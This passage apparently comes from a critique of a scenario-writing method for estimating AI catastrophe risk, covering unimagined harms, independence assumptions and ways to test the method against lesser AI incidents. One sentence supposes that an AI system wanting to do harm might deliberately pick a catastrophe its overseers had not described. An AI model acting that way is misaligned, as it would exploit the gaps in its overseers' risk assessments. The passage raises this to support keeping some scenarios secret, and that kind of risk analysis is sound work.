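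Carpenter and colleagues propose to address harms nobody has imagined by continuing to write new scenarios. They divide possible catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined, and those that "God alone knows". Each new scenario moves a catastrophe from the third group to the second. Some will always remain in the third, and the method gives no estimate of how many. Carpenter and colleagues note that analysts who have worked through hundreds of scenarios may become overconfident about the rest. They also suggest keeping some scenarios secret, because an AI system that wanted to do harm might deliberately choose something its overseers had not described.

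They also assume that catastrophes occur independently, although they recognise that a newly discovered weakness could lead to several attacks in a row and that damage to a power grid could spread to transport and finance. An estimate that ignores these connections will underestimate how likely the worst combinations are, as with the backup pumps.

Carpenter and colleagues say the best way to show that their idea is worthless would be to try it and find that it did little for managers and policymakers. That would test whether people find the figures useful, which they might even if the figures were badly wrong. A stricter test would use new kinds of AI incident that are less severe than catastrophes. Teams could deposit their scenarios, and researchers could later check how many of the new kinds of incident the teams had described before they happened. If few of the agent break-ins of 2026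 would have been on such a list, the writers are probably missing a great deal. Researchers could also compare the underwriters' probabilities with how often the more common incidents occurred. Good results would justify some trust in the figures for catastrophes, if catastrophes are no harder to imagine or estimate than the incidents used in the test.
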